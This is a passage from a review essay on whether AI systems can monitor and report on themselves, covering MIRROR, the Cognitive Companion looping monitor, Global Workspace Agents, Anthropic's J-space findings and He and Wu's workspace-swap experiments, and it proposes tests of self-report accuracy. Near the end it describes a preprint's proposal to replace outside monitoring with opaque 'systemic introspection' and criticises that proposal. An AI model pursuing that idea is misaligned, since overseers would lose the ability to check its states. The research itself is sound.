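METR's investigators call the agents a "collective" and a "swarm", but do not present their findings as a study of distributed cognition. The case fits Hutchins's description better than the guessing game does, because the agents used shared records to pass on information, preserve it and guide what they did next. METR judges that the agents together reached milestones that a single long-running agent probably could not have, but says this is hard to know without further experiments. Ferreira's comparison with separate agents at equal cost would be one such experiment. If Giere is right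 that a system can carry out a cognitive task without knowing its result, then even if the group outperformed separate agents, this would not show that the group knew anything.

### Asking the group

None of these studies applies Hutchins's method in full. METR's investigation comes closest because it followed messages from one agent to another, but its purpose was to explain an incident. None of the studies has a group of agents report on itself, either. Riedl and Ferreira measure groups from outside, and Zhang and colleagues give the log to a separate model.

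A test of group self-report could start from the self-advantage formula. Researchers would ask a member of the group which contribution decided the outcome, and let it use the shared log and its private memory. An outside model of the same ability would answer from the log alone. The researchers would find the right answer by rerunning the task with one message removed or changed at a time. If the member did better than the outside model, its private memory would have added something to the shared log. In a group as large as the one METR studied, no member would remember more than a small part of what happened, so the best report might have to combine accounts from many agents. The researchers would then have to compare that combined account with an outsider's, using the same total compute for each.

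## Architectures said to monitor themselves

Engineers sometimes design one part of a system to monitor the rest. They may call that part an inner monologue or a self-model, and say the whole system has some awareness of itself. This is an architectural claim, a claim that a system has a mental capacity because of how its parts are arranged. Such claims are easy to misjudge because what the engineers built, measured and concluded can be quite different.

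### MIRROR and its first-person summary

Hsing (2025), in *MIRROR*, describes a chatbot that goes on working between messages. It has three parts, each a language model with its own prompt:

- The Talker answers the user straight away.
- The Inner Monologue Manager then writes notes on the conversation under three headings: goals, reasoning and memory.
- The Cognitive Controller merges these notes with its previous summary into a new first-person summary of up to 3,000 tokens. It does not see the conversation itself.

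The Talker reads the latest summary before it answers the next message. In Hsing's example, a user mentions trauma from an avalanche and a preference for safe indoor activities, changes the subject, and later asks about a backcountry skiing trip in the Alps. The notes include the conflict, the controller writes that its response strategy must put the user's safety first, and the Talker expresses concern about the trip.

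Hsing tested MIRROR on CuRaTe, a benchmark in which the user discloses something such as an allergy, the conversation moves on, and the user then asks about an activity that would be unsafe for them. The benchmark has five scenarios with 337 dialogues each, and another language model judges the replies. The table shows each model's success rate.

| Model | Model alone | Full MIRROR | With summary only | With notes only |
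|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 73% | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 72% | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | 85% | 84% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 82% | 87% | 78% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 65% | 82% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 80% | 75% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51% | 78% | 71% | 72% |

The average rose from 69% to 84%, and the summary alone helped every model. This is good evidence that a running summary keeps an important fact in view. The evidence that the parts reinforce each other is weaker. Hsing reports "synergy" in six of the seven models because the full system beat the better of its two parts, but in two of them the margin was one percentage point. Only three models gained more from the full system than the sum of their gains from each part alone.

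The results only partly support Hsing's further argument that the gains are largest where distraction is greatest. The average improvement over the model alone was largest (41.0%) in the scenario with three conflicting preferences, but it was smallest (16.1%) in the scenario with two and 21.2% in the scenario with none.

Hsing describes the three sets of notes as parallel threads, but the model writes them one token at a time in a single response, so the later notes can draw on the earlier ones.

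*Through the Looking Glass* (Hsing, 2026) presents the same results as evidence about access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, reporting and controlling behaviour. Hsing does not claim that MIRROR is conscious, and leaves open whether its first-person wording is self-awareness or "useful linguistic scaffolding". The prompts supply much of that wording. The controller's prompt begins "I am the core awareness of a unified cognitive AI system", so a summary written as a single self shows mainly that the model followed its instructions.

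None of the main experiments in either paper tests whether the summary is accurate as a self-report. The benchmark scores only the replies, and most of the summary is about the user. The statements about the system itself, such as its response strategy, work more like instructions, because the Talker reads them before it replies. A reply may therefore match the strategy only because the Talker followed it.

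A failure Hsing observed also counts against treating the controller as a monitor. When a call to the language model failed, the controller received malformed notes and wrote a corrupted summary, which affected every later reply until someone reset the system.

### A companion for agents that go in circles

Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, built a monitor to detect when agents repeat themselves, drift off the task or get stuck. They made two versions and tested them mainly on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google.

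The text version uses the same model as the agent. After every second step, it reads the agent's last three steps and classifies the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. If it finds a problem, it adds advice to the agent's context. These checks took about 11% of total running time. The other version uses a probe on the activations at layer 28 of 42. The agent computes these activations anyway, so the probe added no measurable time.

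The probe's best AUROC was 0.840, but this comes from 35 examples, only 10 of which showed a problem. Khan and Khan took the labels from the text version, so the figure measures how well the probe predicts another monitor's verdicts, which may be wrong. They chose layer 28 because it scored highest of the four layers they tried, with the other three between 0.72 and 0.78.

A later experiment tested whether the companion improved the agent's work on six tasks. The table gives the effect sizes, which are differences in average quality divided by the spread of the scores. A positive number means the companion helped.

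| Task | Text version | Probe version |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Start-up design | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Database decision | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Reported average | +0.05 | +0.47 |

The probe's average depends heavily on the liar paradox task and falls to about 0.16 without it. Each condition had only three runs, and the model graded its own work. The 0.840 and the +0.47 describe different probes, because this experiment used a newly trained one. That probe had only three examples of a problem, too few to estimate its accuracy.

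Khan and Khan recommend companions for open-ended tasks but not for structured ones such as the last two in the table. Their figures hardly support this. They report an average effect of 0.00 for the probe version on structured tasks, but the average of 0.00 and +0.73 is about +0.37. Their most striking result, a 52% to 62% fall in repetition, comes from two sessions on the liar paradox with the text version. Across all six tasks, that version had almost no effect on repetition.

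Khan and Khan also report that in some runs the agent scored as well as or better than it did alone, even though the companion never intervened. The agent received no advice in these runs, so the monitoring can hardly explain the scores. They suggest that chance or bias in the model's self-grading may be the cause, and either could have affected the other results too. They present the work as a feasibility study and acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

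Even a perfect companion would not make the agent introspective, because it is the companion that judges the agent to be "looping", and the agent supplies only its text or activations. The same is true of activation oracles. The text version of the companion has no privileged access, since anyone with the log could make the same judgement. The probe version uses information that isn't in the log, but anyone with access to the model's activations could train the same probe.

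One could reply that the agent and its companion form a single system that monitors itself. Kammerer and Frankish's definition gives this some support, because the verdict reaches the agent in time to change what it does next. But this claim is about the pair, and doesn't imply that the agent could report on itself without the companion.

In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) defend a broad view of this kind. They treat metacognition as a system's use of information about its own activity to manage what it does next, which can involve several models, tools and people. A module counts only if the system interprets the module's signals and acts on them. The companion meets that condition when its advice changes the agent's next step. Ji and colleagues distinguish metacognition from conscious introspection,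 so a system can satisfy their definition without being able to describe its own states.

The labels for the two systems fit loosely, which is fairly typical. Ji and colleagues found researchers using "metacognitive" for work as varied as prompting techniques, confidence ratings, search planning and decisions about when to use a tool.

### Workspaces that engineers build and workspaces they find

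Many of these designs draw on global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness that Bernard Baars set out in 1988. The theory proposes that many specialized processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for a workspace that can hold only a little information at a time. A person becomes conscious of the winning information when it is broadcast to all the other processes, including those for memory, language and action. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies the theory to failures of perception, such as when people counting one team's passes miss something else in plain view. On this account, the instruction to count reaches every process first and affects what can enter the workspace afterwards.

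*"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) bases a group of language-model agents, called Global Workspace Agents, on global workspace theory. The agents share a short-term memory, which serves as the central hub. In each cycle, an attention agent retrieves relevant memories, a generator proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5. A "meta agent" then picks one and decides whether to reply or continue thinking. The chosen thought enters the shared memory, where all the agents can use it in the next cycle.

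Shang also wants the system to notice when it is stuck. It sorts earlier thoughts into clusters by meaning and estimates the probability that the latest thought belongs to each cluster. From these probabilities it calculates the entropy, the measure of uncertainty used for the two-bit group, and then sets the temperature:

generator's temperature = base temperature + α × exp(−β × entropy)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are two clusters, the base temperature is 0.7, α is 0.6 and β is 2. If the latest thought belongs to one cluster with 98% probability, the entropy (in natural logarithms) is about 0.10 and the temperature rises to about 1.19, which makes the next proposals more varied. If the thought is equally likely to belong to either cluster, the entropy is 0.69 and the temperature is 0.85.

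Shang calls this entropy a measure of the system's diversity of thought. But the formula as written measures how clearly the latest thought fits one cluster. A system moving steadily through several distinct topics could have low entropy at every step and would count as stuck under the formula.

Other parts of Shang's system also do less than their descriptions suggest. Shang describes agents that respond when a broadcast concerns them, but the cycle runs them in a fixed order. A single generator writes all the competing thoughts, whereas in Baars's theory different processes compete. The "Core Self" is a fixed paragraph that gives the system a name and a character. Shang promises a "robust, reproducible engineering framework" in the abstract but reports no measurement there.

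Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare ten older cognitive architectures with recent agent systems, including 42 that focus on a particular mechanism. They say Shang's design has limited working memory, selection and broadcast, but does not learn from results which content to admit. They would not count an ordinary message channel as a global workspace, because nothing in it competes for limited space and there is no winner to broadcast. MIRROR does not fully meet this standard either, because its controller receives all the notes without any competition among them, and the summary goes only to the Talker and back to the controller.

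They also find more broadly that labels such as "memory" and "planner" cover very different mechanisms, so a component's name often doesn't match its function. A single coder made the classifications, which they describe as provisional.

*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which monitors compete to broadcast a signal when an agent's tools have problems. It presents this as an engineering pattern, not a model of cognition.

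In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported finding something like a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the model had not been designed to have one. According to the newspaper Mint, they call it the "J-space", after the Jacobian they used to find it. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-space was strongly connected to the rest of the network and made information available to it.

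In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time. Claude wrote only the numbers, but the researchers found other words inside the network, including "countdown", then "half way" about midway through, and "done" at the end. "Consciousness", "AI" and "Claude" also appeared.

This example shows that the words were present, but not that Claude used them. Anthropic's larger claim is that the J-space holds the thoughts Claude can report, deliberately bring to mind and reason with. To test that claim, researchers have to change the contents of the J-space and check whether Claude's reports and reasoning change to match.

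Anthropic connects the results with access consciousness but says they "don't show Claude can have experiences, or feel things in the way humans do". The researchers read the J-space with their own tool, so it is not a self-report either. They could still use it to test self-reports by asking Claude what it had in mind while counting and comparing the answer with their reading. MIRROR's summary cannot serve as such a check because it is itself text that a model wrote about the system.

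### Three answers to one question

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) shows how researchers can test what a workspace does. Suppose one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. The network correctly answers "Where is the football?" but fails when researchers cut the link between the modules. The message sent over that link may have contained the holder's name, which the second module then looked up in its own records, or it may already have contained the answer, which the second module passed on. Measuring accuracy and cutting the link cannot distinguish these possibilities.

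He and Wu therefore replace the message with one from another story. In the current story, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other story, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

| What the second module does with the new message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room |
| Passes on the other story's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital |

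He and Wu trained four small language models in which a workspace was the only link between modules. The models answered 98% of such questions correctly, and switching off the workspace lowered this by 69 to 78 percentage points. They gave the "hospital" type of answer in 97% of cases with a swapped message and in 0.4% without one. The message worked by changing what the second module looked up. When He and Wu restored the original lookup, the swap lost its effect in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

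Other models with workspaces behaved differently. One hardly used its broadcast. Two others differed only in their training data, but one passed on answers while the other combined the message with its own records. These two had the same architecture and gave the same results in the accuracy test, when the link was cut, and in a simpler kind of swap.

### What the architecture leaves open

These two models are the clearest evidence that a module's name and connections don't establish its function. A similar problem affects modules meant for monitoring. Fan and Lan point out that a log or an evaluator only provides information for self-control unless its diagnosis can change how the running system works.

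By contrast, *The End of Observability* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes replacing the monitoring of AI systems with "systemic introspection", in which a system understands itself through "resonance" between its parts even if outsiders cannot understand it. The proposed architecture is conceptual, and the paper acknowledges that such systems do not yet fully exist. If outsiders could not check a system's states, they also could not tell whether its understanding of itself was correct.

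Better results on a task don't show that a self-report is accurate. MIRROR could score 84% even if its summaries misdescribed how the system reached its replies, as long as they kept mentioning the user's allergy. A simple written reminder of the allergy might also help. Accurate self-reports don't guarantee better results either. After Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injected concepts, injections that pushed the models towards wrong answers succeeded more often.

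A report by one part may also fail to describe the whole system, as each agent's report did in the two-bit group. MIRROR's controller never receives the conversation, and the text version of the companion receives only three steps. A part that reports for the whole system needs information from the other parts, and someone has to check that it combines this information correctly.

Results from a small trained system may not hold for a large one in everyday use. He and Wu's main models have 6.9 million weights, and the researchers could list every route between the modules, whereas a large model has many other routes that could carry the same information. He and Wu did get similar results at one known connection in a model with 1.5 billion weights, which is encouraging, but that model is still far from a commercial system. Size can also matter in the other direction, since Khan and Khan's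 text version did not improve the work of two models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights.

Defenders of these designs can reply that structure makes some functions possible. MIRROR keeps its notes between messages and can consult them later, unlike a chatbot that discards them after each message. Structure can also make a function easier to test. Hsing can switch off MIRROR's parts one at a time and read everything that passes between them, which is harder to do with the activations of a single large model.

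*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes agents with a workspace and a separate self-model, which observes the workspace and the agent's intended actions. In one experiment, the part that chooses actions does not read the self-model. Removing the self-model should abolish the agent's metacognition but leave its performance intact. The intact performance follows from the wiring, so the interesting evidence is the effect on the agent's judgements about itself.

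The defenders are right that a clear structure is an advantage. It makes experiments easier to design, but someone still has to run them.

### Testing one claim in four ways

Researchers could test the claim in MIRROR's skiing example that the summary correctly identifies the user's avalanche trauma as the reason for the system's cautious reply. The four tests below combine methods from the studies described so far and are not an established procedure.

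Researchers could first cut the link by rerunning the conversation with a blank summary. A different reply would show that the summary matters, though not that it is accurate. Hsing's results already suggest that summaries matter on average. If the reply stayed the same, the summary might still have influenced the original, because the Talker also receives the conversation and could detect the trauma from it. The same problem arose when He and Wu studied models with a second route between modules. Cutting the workspace made it seem almost unnecessary, but swapping messages still changed the answers.

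The researchers would next check the content by removing the avalanche trauma from the conversation, letting MIRROR write new notes and a new summary, and asking about the skiing trip again. Backcountry skiing is dangerous for anyone, so the system might give much the same warning. If it did, the original summary would have been right about the user but probably wrong about the reason for the reply.

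Replacing the summary with one from another conversation would show how the Talker uses it. Suppose the new summary describes someone who is afraid of flying and wants to visit a museum abroad. A Talker that ignores the new summary will still warn about avalanches, and one that copies from it will discuss the museum. If the Talker suggests going to the Alps by train, it has combined the new summary with the current question.

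The researchers would then give the same notes and previous summary to an outsider, another model of equal ability, and compare how well it and the controller name the fact most likely to decide the reply. They would find the right answers by removing one fact at a time. If the controller were right in 80 of 100 conversations and the outsider in 79, the self-advantage would be 0.01, which is no real evidence of privileged access. A result like this seems likely because everything the controller learns about the system reaches it as text, but the summary could still be a useful record.

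Finally, the researchers would repeat the tests on a larger scale, with newer models and much longer conversations. Hsing's benchmark results cover seven models, and the accuracy of the summaries needs to be tested as broadly. Longer conversations could change the outcome because MIRROR cuts the history to 20,000 tokens, keeping the user's first message and the most recent exchanges. If the user mentioned the avalanche in between, that mention could be cut, leaving the Talker with only the summary to rely on for that information. Blanking the summary would then have a larger effect, and a mistake in it would be harder for the Talker to correct.
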